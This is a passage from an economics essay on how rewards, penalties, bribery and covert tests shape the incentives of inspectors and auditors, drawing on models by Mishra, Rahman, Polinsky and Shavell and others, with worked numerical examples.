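The advantage of using bribes disappears if the penalties are fines that the principal can collect. Suppose the operator's penalty of 100 is a fine. When the inspector hides a violation, the agency collects the fine only if an outsider exposes it, so it loses 90 on average. If the agency offered her that 90 as a reward for reporting, she would accept, and the extra 90 in fines would pay for the reward. The agency would be no worse off than under the bribe scheme.

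The agency would be much better off with an honest inspector, because it could pay her 10 for each report instead of 90. Per inspection, it would collect an average of 11 in fines and pay 1 in rewards, for a net gain of 10. Under the bribe scheme, it would collect 2 and pay nothing. Bac and Bag find that a principal who can collect fines never gains by choosing the bribe scheme and will prefer an honest supervisor.

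Bac and Bag's case for bribes therefore holds only if the agent can pay the supervisor a large bribe but the principal can't collect a comparable fine from the agent. They argue that this is common in government, where it would be unusual to let corrupt officials buy their way out of punishment. Officials can also hide their wealth from the authorities. Bac and Bag think real penalties fall somewhere between purely monetary and purely nonmonetary.

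The scheme also keeps the principal from learning what the supervisor found. That matters little in the basic model, because the principal can't revoke a licence even if it learns that the holder was unqualified. Bac and Bag say their main results also hold if it can. An environmental agency, however, wants to stop the discharge as well as punish the operator. An inspector who takes a bribe to stay silent may have deterred other violations, but this discharge continues.

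### How bribes weaken deterrence

In Bac and Bag's model, the supervisor collects a bribe equal to the full value of her silence to the offender. Polinsky and Shavell assume instead that the offender keeps some of the gain, so a bribe costs him less than the fine it replaces. If the fine is $10,000 and the two sides split the gain equally, he pays a $5,000 bribe. Doubling the fine would restore deterrence, but the state can't do that in their model because the fine already equals everything the offender owns.

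In Polinsky and Shavell's numerical example, people can gain from $0 to $2,000 by committing an act that does $1,500 of harm. The state catches 11% of offenders and fines them $10,000. Without corruption, the expected fine is $1,100, so only people who would gain more than that commit the act. If enforcers take bribes worth 70% of the fine, the expected payment falls to $770. Enforcers can also extort money from innocent people by threatening to frame them, which costs an innocent person an expected $231. Committing the act then adds only $539 to what a person expects to pay, less than half the original $1,100. Social welfare, which they define as offenders' gains minus harm and enforcement costs, falls from −$98 to −$289.

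This appears to contradict the finding that bribes support monitoring because the two models treat effort differently. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the state decides how many offenders to catch by choosing how much to spend, and enforcers never shirk, so removing bribery restores the full fine without reducing the chance of detection. The table for the running example shows both effects. A violator who splits the gain with a corrupt inspector expects to lose 33.75. With an honest inspector, the expected loss rises to 55 if the inspector looks and falls to 10 if the inspector doesn't.

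In an earlier version of their paper, Polinsky and Shavell add that penalties for bribery can be worthwhile even if they don't stop it, because they raise the offender's total cost, meaning the bribe plus the expected penalty for paying it. The inspector's expected penalty of 70 raises the operator's cost because the operator has to compensate her for part of it. This effect ends when she stops looking, which can't happen in a model with fixed effort.

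Rewards are riskier if enforcers can invent violations. Suppose the state has a 10% chance of detecting bribery or framing, and fines everyone involved $10,000. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a reward of about $1,100 or less would make framing unprofitable, but ending bribery would take at least $8,000, so no single reward can do both. They show that the best reward is either the highest one that deters framing, which leaves bribery in place, or the lowest that ends bribery, which leaves extortion in place.

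Khalil and colleagues would rather tolerate bribery than extortion when the supervisor and agent can forge evidence together. A bribe at least costs the agent money when he appears to have broken the rules, whereas extortion takes money from an agent who followed them. In their model, the supervisor collects information without effort, so this argument for allowing bribery is separate from the need to pay her for effort.

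### Can an official reward replace the bribe?

Many agencies cannot easily raise the reward for finding a violation. In *Corruption under moral hazard*, a theoretical paper for the World Bank, Eskeland and Thiele (1999) consider the head of a tax agency whose collectors may take bribes from taxpayers. The head can eliminate bribery with enough investigations, large enough rewards and steep enough penalties. If those rewards and penalties are limited, some corruption remains even under the best available policy, and an anticorruption campaign that leaves the limits in place does more harm than good.

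Their example is an agency that has a flat, rigid pay scale and needs a lot of evidence to prove bribery, so it can do little to reward good employees or punish dishonest ones. Eskeland and Thiele find that raising salaries without raising expected penalties costs more than it gains, which fits the effort condition, since that condition doesn't depend on the wage.

They recommend changes that let agencies tie pay and punishment more closely to performance, such as better courts, a freer press and easier access to information. Their model assumes that the agency can commit to how often it will investigate bribery. An independent anticorruption commission, like those in Hong Kong and New South Wales, is one way to make that commitment.

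Whether stamping out bribes reduces monitoring therefore depends on the largest reward the principal can offer. In the running example, an agency that can pay 90 for a reported violation can outbid the operator, so even a corruptible inspector will look and report. An agency that can pay at least 10 but less than 90 can't outbid him, but it can suppress bribery by other means without losing the inspector's effort, provided it raises the reward before the crackdown begins. Otherwise, she will stop looking until the reward rises. If the agency can pay no more than 5, only the bribe gives her enough reason to look, so a successful crackdown will leave the plant without an effective inspection.

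## Can rewards and penalties for effort encourage concealment?

If the official reward for reporting an offence is less than the agent would pay to hide it, the reward raises the bribe the supervisor can demand but doesn't end the bribery. Mishra (2000), in *Hierarchies, incentives and collusion in a model of enforcement*, works out what happens when the supervisor and the agent both respond to the higher bribe.

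In the simplest version of his model, one person decides whether to commit an offence worth B to him, and one supervisor decides how hard to look. Catching him for certain would require effort E from her, and a 50% chance of catching him would require half as much. If she catches him, she can either take a bribe or report him. If she reports him, he pays a fine f and she earns a reward r. Nobody else can expose the offence, so he will pay up to f for her silence, she will accept anything above r, and they settle halfway, at (f + r)/2. She reports him only if r is greater than f, which is essentially the reporting condition with no outside exposure.

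Suppose the offence is worth B = 6 to the offender, the fine is f = 16 and full effort costs the supervisor E = 6. Without a reward the bribe is 8, and a reward of r = 8 raises it to 12. The offender then breaks even if his chance of being caught is 6/12, or 50%, and the supervisor breaks even on looking if the chance of an offence is also 50%. Neither chance can stay far from 50% for long. If offences were more common, she would look as hard as she could and nobody would offend, but if nobody offended, she would stop looking. In general, the chance of an offence is 2E/(f + r) and the chance of catching an offender is 2B/(f + r).

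| Reward | Bribe | Chance of an offence | Chance of catching an offender | Supervisor's expected income | What she does with a find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 75% | 75% | 4.5 | Sells her silence |
| 8 | 12 | 50% | 50% | 3 | Sells her silence |
| 20 | None | 30% | 37.5% | 2.25 | Reports it |

The reward of 8 cuts offences by a third, and the principal never has to pay it. The chance that an offence occurs and the supervisor catches it falls from 56% to 25%, so she also has fewer offences to hide. But every detected offence still ends in a bribe. The principal receives no reports before or after the change, so it can't learn from them that offences have fallen.

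The supervisor also monitors less, which is surprising given Bardhan's account of Mookherjee and Png, where a higher reward makes the inspector monitor more. Mishra's supervisor would also have monitored more if offences had stayed at 75%, since full effort would have earned her 9 in bribes at a cost of 6. Offenders anticipate this and offend less, until monitoring is only just worthwhile for her. Her total bribe income falls from 4.5 to 3 even though each bribe is larger, and in both cases it exactly covers the cost of her effort.

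A field experiment covering 482 tax units in Punjab, Pakistan, gives some support to the prediction about bribes. Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2014), in *Tax Farming Redux*, studied performance pay for property tax collectors and found that after two years the units with performance pay collected about 10% more than the others. The extra revenue came from a small number of properties that the collectors began to tax at their true value. For most properties in the areas with performance pay, tax payments were no higher but reported bribes were. Mishra's model accounts for the higher bribes but not for the revenue, because in the model no deal ever fails while the reward is below the fine, whereas some deals in Punjab apparently did fail.

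### Why a supervisor might want to seem lazy

A supervisor who earns rewards or bribes when she finds violations needs agents to commit violations. Mishra points out that the supervisor would therefore like agents to believe that she is lazy and corrupt.

With the reward at 8, an agent will offend if he thinks the supervisor catches fewer than half of all offenders. If she is actually looking as hard as she can, she catches him, collects a bribe of 12 and keeps 6 after the cost of her effort. She keeps nothing when he judges her effort correctly. She also benefits from seeming corrupt. Suppose agents believe that she catches 45% of offenders. If they think she is honest, they expect an offence to cost them 45% of the fine, or 7.2, which is more than the 6 they would gain. If they think she takes bribes, they expect it to cost 45% of 12, or 5.4, so they offend.

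She probably couldn't keep this up, since agents she has caught would presumably warn others. Mishra's model covers a single encounter, so it can't show how long a false reputation would last.

If agents know how hard a supervisor looks for offences, she can tempt them to offend only by actually looking less hard. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2014), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, analyse an inspector whose pay can depend only on the number of offenders she catches. The principal sees neither her effort nor the number of offences, but potential offenders know their chance of being caught.

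Suppose people's gains from an offence are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the fine is 1. If the inspector catches 20% of offenders, everyone who would gain more than 0.2 offends, which is 80 people in every 100, and she catches 16 of them. If she catches 80% of offenders, only 20 in every 100 offend, and she again catches 16. The principal has to pay her the same amount in both cases, so the inspector chooses the lower effort.

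The number of detections is highest when the inspector catches half of all offenders and half the population offends. No payment for detections, however large, will make her look harder than that. A higher fine doesn't reduce offending either. If the fine doubles to 2, detections peak when she catches only 25% of offenders, and half the population still offends. The inspector in this example hides nothing and takes no bribes, but the reward alone gives her an interest in letting offences continue.

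### When a find exposes an old miss

Penalties create a different motive for concealment. Suppose the inspector searches a chemical plant one year and misses a discharge. The next year she finds it, along with evidence that it was already happening during her first visit. The agency penalises her for any miss that comes to light, even if she reveals it herself. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from a published model.

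If she reports the discharge, she earns the reward r and pays the penalty S for the earlier miss, so she receives r − S. If she says nothing, an outsider exposes the discharge with probability a, and she expects to lose a·S. She reports only if r − S is at least −a·S, which gives

**r ≥ (1 − a)·S.**

If the reward is 10, the penalty is 50 and the chance of exposure is 10%, reporting would leave her 40 worse off, while silence would leave her 5 worse off on average. She therefore hides the find without a bribe, even if the operator doesn't know she found anything. With the same reward and chance of exposure, any penalty above about 11 is enough to keep her quiet.

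The same penalty has the opposite effect when a find reveals no old miss. If the operator would lose 100, as in the running example, a penalty of 50 lowers the reward needed for honest reporting from 90 to 85. If the find does reveal an old miss, the penalty raises the reward needed to 0.9 × (100 + 50), or 135, because the agency has to beat the operator's bribe and also make up for the penalty it would impose.

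Diligent inspectors face this problem too. In the running example, a diligent inspector misses a violation at one plant in ten. If those violations continue and she searches just as hard the following year, she will find half of them, so at one plant in twenty she will find evidence against herself. Tirole's colonel, who had supervised his regiment too loosely, had a similar reason to stay silent, but the inspector may have done nothing wrong.

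The agency could forgive any miss that the inspector reports herself. She would then always do better by reporting, but she could put off a search this year and still collect the reward for the same violation next year, though an outsider might expose it first. Alternatively, the agency could punish concealment more heavily than an honest miss. With a 10% chance of exposure, the penalty for concealment would have to be at least 400 to offset the 40 she loses by reporting. The agency would also have to prove that she had found the violation and kept quiet, which it usually can't observe.

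A supervisor can face the same choice even when nobody fines her. Corona and Randhawa (2010), in *The Auditor's Slippery Slope*, model a manager and an auditor who interact over two periods. The auditor's only motive is its reputation in the market for audit services, which develops over those periods. Corona and Randhawa show that concern for reputation can itself lead an audit firm to misreport, and that a strategic manager can draw the firm down a slippery slope.

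The inspector's calculation suggests one way this can happen, with lost clients in place of the penalty S. An auditor who approved last year's accounts can't expose a continuing fraud this year without also revealing that the earlier opinion was wrong. Corona and Randhawa show that reputation can do harm under some circumstances, but they don't show how often those circumstances arise.

Something close to this happened at ESM Government Securities, a Florida securities dealer whose collapse in 1985 set off a banking crisis in Ohio. Its auditor, Jose Gomez, pleaded guilty to Ohio charges of knowingly certifying false accounts for 1982 through 1984. According to his lawyer, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Accountant Pleads Guilty in ESM Case*, Gomez learned of the losses after two years and chose not to report them or withdraw his earlier audit statements.

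Gomez's lawyer denied that he took kickbacks but said he had accepted loans from ESM officials and had not repaid some of them. A lawyer for the Securities and Exchange Commission said an auditor had accepted $125,000 from ESM to issue false data, according to the Los Angeles Times article *House Panel Questions SEC Head on ESM Case*. Wanting to hide his earlier failure and wanting the money would each explain Gomez's silence, and a defence lawyer has an obvious reason to stress the first.

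One argument for rotating supervisors is that a new supervisor has no past failures to detect problems that they might want to hide. This is separate from Tirole's point that long acquaintance makes it easier to trade favours. Singer and Zhang (2018), in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, found that companies discover and correct errors in their accounts more slowly when they have had the same audit firm for longer. According to the trade publication CFO, misstatements lasted on average a little under a year when the auditor had been there for three years or less, and about a year and a half when it had been there for eleven years or more.

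Companies that keep their auditors may differ from those that change them, so Singer and Zhang also studied companies that had to find new auditors when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002. These companies' misstatements came to light faster than those of comparable companies that kept their auditors. The difference could arise because auditors hide their own past misses, or because familiar auditors grow careless or friendly with the client.

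Rotation also has drawbacks. Cheynel and Zhou (2024) estimated a model of the audit market in which experience with a client makes audits cheaper and better. When they simulated mandatory rotation, misstatements increased, partly because new auditors did worse work and partly because audit firms invested less in clients they would soon lose.

### Flat fees, pay for finds and pay by outcome

A flat fee gives a supervisor no reason to want violations or to hide one she missed earlier, but it doesn't motivate her to look for them or to refuse a bribe.

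Mishra briefly considers paying supervisors according to how much offending there is. This reverses the incentive to seem lazy, because a supervisor who earns most when nobody offends wants agents to think her diligent and honest. But if everyone complies, she already earns the maximum and has no need to monitor, and once agents notice that she has stopped, they may offend again. Mishra expects her to keep up her effort if she deals with agents repeatedly and has a reputation to protect, but he leaves analyzing such schemes to future research.

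Pay by outcome doesn't rule out bribery either. In Mishra's example, a regulator can measure the total pollution from two identical firms but not how much comes from each. If both pollute or neither does, the regulator can tell from the total, and the inspector reports truthfully. If only one does, the inspector can take a bribe from the polluter to misreport, or demand one from the clean firm to tell the truth. Mishra proposes letting firms present hard evidence that they did not pollute and punishing false reports. But a chemical plant would struggle to produce such evidence for a whole year.

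The principal also needs a measure of the outcome that doesn't come from the supervisor. If an agency pays an inspector a bonus of 10 for a year without reported violations, she loses the bonus by reporting one. She would therefore do better not to look for violations, and to hide any she happened to find.

| Pay scheme | Shirking | Collusion | Other effects on reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | No relief, because looking earns nothing | No relief, because reporting earns nothing | No reason to hide old misses or invent finds |
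| Reward per find, below the agent's highest bribe | Relieves it, but effort can fall as offences become rarer | Raises the bribe without ending it | She gains if violations continue, and may invent finds if evidence is soft |
| Reward per find, above the agent's highest bribe | Relieves it, with the same limit | Prevents it | Inventing finds becomes more profitable |
| Penalty for exposed misses | Relieves it if exposure is likely enough | Relieves it for a first find | She may hide finds that reveal old misses |
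| Pay by an independently measured outcome | Relieves it if her effort or reputation deters agents | Relieves it only if reporting improves the outcome enough to outweigh the bribe | She may threaten innocent agents if the measure can't show who offended |
| Pay by the outcome in her own reports | Worsens it | Worsens it | She gains by hiding every find |

Combining two of these schemes can leave the principal worse off than using one alone. Buechel and Muehlheusser also consider an inspector who dislikes crime, and a payment that falls as crime rises would give her the same incentive. Suppose catching a share p of offenders costs her p², and she loses 1.5 times the share of the population that offends. With no reward for detections, she does best to catch 75% of offenders, and 25% of people offend. If the principal adds a reward of 2 for each detection, the inspector catches only 58% of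 offenders, because she now profits from having more of them to catch, and offending rises to 42%. Detections also rise, so the principal could easily conclude that the reward is working.

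## What if the two sides agree in advance that the supervisor will not look?

When an operator pays an inspector in advance not to look, the collusion takes the form of shirking. An inspector who takes a bribe to hide a violation has already done the work of finding it, and a laboratory may hold a copy of her results. If the operator instead pays her before the inspection to stay in the site office, she saves that effort and there is no evidence to destroy.

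Mishra and Samuel (2017), in *Preemptive bribery and incomplete information*, give two reasons to expect deals made before inspection. The supervisor and the agent save the cost of inspection, and no evidence exists that could leak and convict them both. Mishra and Samuel describe advance bribery as quite common and cite research by Barron and Olken on trucking, where bribes are paid both before and after inspection.

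An advance agreement also makes some remedies for concealment ineffective. If the agency punishes hidden finds more heavily than honest misses, the extra penalty does not apply to an inspector who never looked, because she has no find to hide. She can still lose S if an outsider exposes the violation, but so can an inspector who searched and missed it.

### The reward that blocks the deal

The inspector and the operator can strike a deal whenever their combined payoff is higher if she doesn't look, because one can then pay the other enough to leave both better off. The following derivation is an illustration, not a published result, though Açıkgöz compares joint payoffs in the same way. It assumes that a dollar paid in secret is worth as much to the inspector as to the operator, that they make every deal that would benefit both, and that she keeps her promise not to look. Neither of them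 knows whether there is a violation, such as a leak in a buried pipe.

If she looks and reports honestly, the pair together expect

w + v·d·r − c − v·(1 − d)·a·S − v·d·P − v·(1 − d)·a·P.

The last two terms are the operator's expected penalties, first for a violation she finds and then for one she misses and an outsider exposes. The rest is her own expected payoff. If she doesn't look, the pair expect

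w − v·a·S − v·a·P.

Looking is at least as good for the pair if the first expression is at least as large as the second. The wage cancels, and dividing what remains by v·d gives

**r + a·S ≥ (1 − a)·P + c/(v·d).**

The right-hand side is the minimum reward for honest reporting plus the minimum reward for effort. If the two sides could collude only after the supervisor found a violation, the larger of the two minimums would be enough. She would already have done the search, so the reward would only have to exceed the bribe. When they can agree before she searches, the reward must also compensate her for the effort that the deal would save her.

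In the running example, the agency needs a reward of 90 + 10 = 100 to prevent this agreement. Suppose it offers 95. The inspector then earns 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 on average if she looks, while the operator saves 0.1 × 90 = 9 on average if she doesn't. He can pay her 8.75 to stay away, which leaves each of them 0.25 better off, even though she would have reported any violation she found.

| Case (S = 0) | Reward needed for effort and honest reporting | Reward that also blocks an advance agreement | Expected reward per inspection, before and after |
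|---|---|---|---|
| v = 20%, P = 100 | 90 | 100 | 9 and 10 |
| v = 20%, P = 8 | 10 | 17.2 | 1 and 1.72 |
| v = 2%, P = 100 | 100 | 190 | 1 and 1.9 |

Blocking advance agreements at most doubles the reward, because the sum of the two minimums is never more than twice the larger. The reward nearly doubles in the last row, where violations are rare and the two minimums are almost equal.

Operators often know that they are discharging waste. If the inspector also knows this when they bargain, v becomes 1, the extra term falls to c/d, and a reward of 92 is enough. The saved effort matters less because, by agreeing not to look, she would give up a 50% chance of the reward instead of a 10% chance.

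### Higher rewards can move the bribe forward

Rewards between 90 and 100 stop the inspector from taking a bribe to hide what she finds, but not from taking one to avoid looking. Samuel (2009), in *Preemptive collusion among corruptible law enforcers*, goes further and concludes that raising the supervisor's reward discourages concealment after a find but can encourage bribes before any search. The running example suggests one way this could happen. At a reward of 80, a pair with no deal in the morning could still make one after she found something. At 95 they can't, so they have to make any deal before she looks.

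Samuel also finds that privatising law enforcement can always eliminate bribes paid after a violation is found, but cannot eliminate bribes paid in advance. If a private enforcer keeps the whole fine and nobody else can expose the violation, a fine of 100 moves from the operator to the enforcer. Together the pair neither gain nor lose by the fine, but the search costs them 1, so they are better off without it. Changing that would take a reward of 110, which is more than the fine brings in.

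Advance agreements also weaken the case for letting bribes pay for monitoring. An inspector who plans to sell whatever she finds expects 9 in bribes for work that costs her 1. Both she and the operator gain if he pays her 8.5 to stay away. If he pays before deciding whether to pollute, the bribe is the same either way, so only the risk of outside exposure deters him.

### What an empty report is worth

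In the thesis model used earlier, a worker's effort costs him 10, and he earns 25 unless the supervisor proves that output was low. Here, monitoring also costs her 1. If both do their jobs, his expected pay is 22.5, or 12.5 after the cost of his effort. If neither does anything, she has no evidence and he collects the full 25. The two are therefore better off idle unless her expected pay for doing her job is at least 13.5. Only 2.5 was needed to stop her from concealing evidence later, so the owner's expected wage bill rises from 25 to 36. When the supervisor monitors effort instead of output and always obtains proof, Açıkgöz finds that the bill exactly doubles.

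Any pay that prevents an advance agreement also gives the supervisor a reason to look, but in this model it may not stop her from hiding what she finds. She can find two kinds of evidence, and the owner could pay the whole 13.5 as a bonus for proving that output was high. She would then still take a bribe to hide proof that output was low. The plant inspector can find only one kind of evidence, so a reward of 100 prevents both the advance agreement and a later deal to hide the evidence.

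The owner may also want to pay the supervisor not to monitor. If monitoring costs her 3 and the worker's expected pay under monitoring is 22.5, her and the owner's combined cost is 25.5. If she doesn't monitor, their only cost is the 25 that the worker is paid when she reports nothing. Açıkgöz proposes raising that pay to 26 so that the owner no longer gains when she doesn't monitor.

Deniz (2010), in *A Study of Incentives in Three Layer Hierarchies*, finds that pay that prevents later concealment also prevents an advance agreement. The important difference from Açıkgöz's example is that Deniz's scheme pays neither the supervisor nor the agent for an empty report. She explains her result by the fact that not monitoring and reporting nothing lead to the same wage, and that the supervisor's pay already covers the cost of monitoring. Both are also true of Açıkgöz's example, so they can't be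 the whole explanation.

The same reasoning applies when the owner pays the worker only for proof that he worked, as in the example based on Kessler. The worker would not pay the supervisor to stay away, because he would then lose his wage. Açıkgöz's owner also pays for an empty report, so that he himself is not tempted to hide good news, and that payment makes the advance agreement attractive.

Bac and Kucuksenel recommend widening the gap between the principal's payment for an empty report and its payment for one with evidence. They find that the principal can ignore advance agreements if supervision is cheap and likely to produce information. In the running example, the extra term is never quite zero, but if looking cost 0.1 instead of 1, it would add only 1 to the reward of 90.

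### Will she keep her promise?

An inspector who has taken 8.75 to stay away can still look. At a reward of 95, looking would earn her another 8.5 on average, so the operator has good reason to doubt her promise. Without enforcement, she would keep it only if she had nothing to gain by looking, and in that case he had no need to pay her.

If the operator pays the supervisor afterwards, and only for a clean report, she can still search, collect his money if she finds nothing, and claim the reward if she finds something. To remove that temptation, he would have to promise her at least 85, far more than the 9 her absence is worth to him.

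An operator who pays an inspector not to look needs to see whether she looks, and at a chemical plant he often can. He knows whether she left the site office, and he can pay her as she drives away. An auditor's client likewise knows which records the auditor requested. An inspector who can take samples from a public bridge downstream has more difficulty selling a promise not to look, because the operator can't tell whether she has been there.

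Mishra and Samuel assume that the supervisor can commit not to investigate. Açıkgöz assumes that the deal is enforced, and suggests that repeated dealings enforce it in practice. At a reward of 95, this would require a very patient inspector. If the operator pays in advance every year, an inspector who breaks the agreement gains 8.5 once and loses 0.25 in each later year, so the arrangement would have to last 34 more years for honouring it to be worthwhile. Enforcement through repeated dealings is more plausible when the deal is worth much more to the pair than honest inspection.

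The other two assumptions also favour the deal. If the operator can pay only in favours, and each dollar he spends is worth 50 cents to the inspector, the reward needed to block an advance agreement falls from 100 to 55. The first term falls from 90 to 45, but the 10 for effort stays the same because the inspector saves that effort without any transfer from the operator.

Bargaining can fail if the operator doesn't know the smallest bribe the inspector would accept. Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, study a monitor and an agent who may agree to destroy evidence. They show that the principal can benefit from randomising the monitor's incentives and telling only her the result. To apply this to an advance agreement, the principal might set a reward of 91 for half the inspectors and 99 for the other half. The operator's best offer is then 8.1, which inspectors with the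 lower reward accept and the others refuse. If every inspector had a reward of 95, he would offer 8.5 and all of them would accept. Ortner and Chassang caution that the value of randomising depends on what private information the two sides already have.

### What an offer gives away

An operator who knows his plant is clean has nothing to fear from an inspector who can't forge evidence, so he won't pay her to stay away. If an operator does offer to pay, the inspector can infer that there is probably something to find.

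Mishra and Samuel ask whether the supervisor's ignorance is enough to prevent advance bribery. Their supervisor can see that a firm pollutes but must work to prove whether its waste is high or low, which determines the fine. The size of a firm's bribe can reveal its type. In the outcome they consider most reasonable, the two types offer different bribes, and the supervisor accepts them with different probabilities. High-waste firms always bribe her and escape prosecution, while low-waste firms are sometimes prosecuted. The supervisor's ignorance alone therefore does very little to protect the regulator, and it does not stop the worst polluters from paying bribes.

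Mishra and Samuel find, however, that advance bribery can disappear completely if knowing a firm's type helps the supervisor collect evidence. Suppose the plant inspector's reward is 91, and an operator in violation expects her to look. If he says nothing, he expects to lose 55. If he makes an offer and her chance of finding the violation stays at 50%, she wants at least 0.5 × 91 − 1 = 44.5. Including the remaining risk of exposure, the deal costs him 54.5, slightly less than saying nothing. But if the offer helps her work out where to search and raises her chance to 60%, she wants at least 53.6 and the deal costs him 63.6, so he does better to keep quiet and hope she misses the violation.

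This protection depends on the operator knowing more than the inspector, because otherwise she learns nothing from an offer to pay.

### A shirker need not be bribed

An inspector who is paid a flat fee and wouldn't take a bribe to hide what she finds has no reason to look, so the operator doesn't need to pay her to stay away. Açıkgöz notes that a supervisor may choose not to monitor even without a bribe. An investigator who searched the inspector's bank records would correctly conclude that she had not colluded, but the plant would be monitored no better than if she had.

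Offering the supervisor money could even leave the operator worse off. Suppose her reward is 5, which is too little to make looking worthwhile when only one plant in five has a violation. If an offer convinces her that this plant has one, looking earns her 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 on average and costs her 1. He would then have to pay her at least 1.5 not to look, although she would not have looked without the offer.

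If the agency raises the reward to 50, a corruptible inspector can charge the operator at least 4 to stay away, even when neither side knows whether there is a violation. The agency sees no change because she still files clean reports and never claims the reward, but the operator now pays for an absence that he used to get free from a shirker.

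## Can secret tests or a second supervisor cure both failures?

An inspector can stay in the site office and file a clean report because the agency doesn't know what she would have found. If the agency secretly arranged some of the violations itself, it would know what she should find at those plants and could pay her for reporting it. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010) builds a theory of supervision on this idea, starting with the example of a restaurant.

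Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to check every night whether the money in the till matches the bills. Only Bob sees the result, and he can make one up as well as hide it. If Ann pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he will report one every night without counting. If she pays him a bonus for reporting no mismatch, he will report that every night instead, also without counting. A flat wage, as with Tirole's engineer, gives him no reason to lie, but also no reason to count.

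Ann's solution is to secretly take money out of the till on some nights. She pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch on those nights and a match on the others. Bob has to count the money to find out which report will earn his wage. If he invents a mismatch on a night when Ann left the till alone, he loses his pay.

The scheme works less well if other people steal too. Suppose Ann takes money on 10% of nights and a waiter takes some on another 2%. Bob should still report every mismatch he finds, because Ann is usually the cause. But when the waiter is the thief, Bob loses his wage for reporting honestly, because Ann can't distinguish his report from a guess. If the waiter confesses to Bob first, Bob is better off reporting that everything matched, even without a bribe.

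### A worker with secret instructions

Rahman's formal model has an owner, a worker and a supervisor. The worker and the supervisor each value a day's rest at 1. The owner secretly tells the worker to work with probability μ and to shirk otherwise. The supervisor sees what the worker did only if he watches. He then reports either "worked" or "shirked", and the owner pays him only if his report matches the worker's instruction. The payment is 1/μ if the instruction was to work and 1/(1 − μ) if it was to shirk.

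With μ = 0.9, these payments are 1.11 and 10. A supervisor who watches and reports truthfully earns 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 on average. If he rests and always reports "worked", he earns 1 on average and gets rest worth 1 to him, for the same total of 2.

| What the supervisor does | Average pay | Value of rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches and reports truthfully | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Rests and always reports "worked" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
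| Rests and always reports "shirked" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rests after the worker reveals the instruction | 2 | 1 | 3 |

At these payments he is only just willing to watch. Doubling them would make him clearly prefer watching, because it would be worth 4 to him, while resting and giving a fixed report would be worth only 3.

The owner needs to know the instruction for each day, not just how often the worker shirks. Rahman explains why in an earlier draft, *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2009). If the owner looked only at the supervisor's reports, the supervisor could rest and report "worked" on nine days in ten, chosen at random, and his record would look like a diligent supervisor's. But his reports would match the day's instruction only 82% of the time.

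Tests reduce output, since the worker produces nothing on the days when he follows an instruction to shirk. The owner can test less often, but must then pay the supervisor more for detecting the shirking. If the owner tests on one day in a hundred instead of one in ten, the payment for a correct report of "shirked" rises from 10 to 100. An owner who can pay no more than 20 has to test on at least one day in twenty. Rahman points out that the test needn't interrupt production if the worker can instead do something harmless that the supervisor has to notice, such as change the colour of his socks.

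In the model, the owner doesn't need the endless chain of supervisors that the question in Rahman's title seems to call for. If a shortcut changes how likely the supervisor is to make a given report, for at least some behaviour by the worker, the owner can set a test that catches it. The remaining shortcuts never change what he would report, whatever the worker does, so he still detects shirking as well as before and nobody has to stop him.

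### When the worker gives the answer away

The worker knows the instruction, and the scheme fails if he tells the supervisor. The supervisor can then rest, give the right answer every day and end up with 3 instead of 2. The worker also gains, because when the owner tells him to work, he can rest and the supervisor will report that he worked.

Rahman calls this failure to withstand collusion a notable weakness of his contracts. His partial defence is that if the supervisor ignores whatever the worker tells him, the worker has no reason to tell him anything. Silence is therefore one stable outcome, though the two have an obvious interest in reaching the other, in which the worker talks and the supervisor listens.

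The owner can also give the worker a reason to lie to the supervisor. Rahman describes a revised scheme that pays the worker when he was instructed to shirk and the supervisor wrongly reports "worked". The supervisor then can't trust a free tip, but he can still pay the worker for a true one. Suppose the owner asks the supervisor to watch every day, and μ is again 0.9. On a day when the worker is instructed to shirk, an honest tip costs him 1, because the supervisor will then report correctly. The same tip earns the supervisor 10. The supervisor could offer the worker 5, payable once he receives the 10, and both would be better off. Rahman concedes that the owner can't prevent this sale.

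He says the owner could prevent it with a second worker. He outlines a scheme in which the owner sometimes tells one worker to shirk but never both. A supervisor who gets one worker's instruction wrong pays a penalty to the other worker, and one who gets both wrong pays both workers a very large penalty. A supervisor with little money couldn't pay the very large penalty, so limited liability is a problem here too.

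Rahman treats collusion as a further problem that he has not tried to solve in general, and adds that it depends on whether the supervisor and the worker can communicate. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2012), the version published in the American Economic Review, again presents the contract as a way to motivate a supervisor whose observations are private and costly. The contract addresses shirking, but it does not stop a worker from selling the supervisor the answers to the secret tests.

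The till is safer in this respect because Ann takes the money herself, so only she could tell Bob which nights are tests. A principal who needs other people's help to run a test has to worry that they might sell information about it.

### Covert tests in practice

Rahman collects many real examples of such tests. The United States Transportation Security Administration tests airport screeners by adding images of bombs to their screens and sending people through checkpoints with hidden weapons. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, smuggled nuclear materials across the US border to test patrols and made false complaints about unfair labour practices to see how the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division would respond. Retailers hire mystery shoppers. Requesters on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, have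 mixed images of known quality in with the ones they want checked. A regulator could likewise give testers an AI model with a planted capability.

These examples show that covert testing is common, but they don't measure how much harder anyone looks because of it. They also differ in how easily word of the test can leak. A computer can add an image of a bomb to a screener's display without anyone knowing beforehand, but a person has to carry a hidden weapon through the checkpoint and might warn a friend.

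In the running example, planting violations would help the agency when real ones are rare. With violations at only 2% of plants, the inspector needed a reward of 100 to make looking worthwhile. If the agency planted violations at another 18% of plants, she would expect to find something in 10% of inspections, and a reward of 10 would be enough. The agency would still pay her an average of 1 per inspection, but it would never have to pay 100 at once. It would also have to pay for planting the violations.

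A planted violation gives the inspector a reason to look, but it doesn't stop her from taking a bribe to hide a real one. If only guilty operators offer bribes, she can infer from an offer that the violation isn't a test. Some police departments have therefore tested for corruption directly. Rahman quotes the criminologist Lawrence Sherman's account of internal investigators who dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand in the full amount. Investigators also set up fake gambling operations to see whether officers would try to arrange payments for protection.

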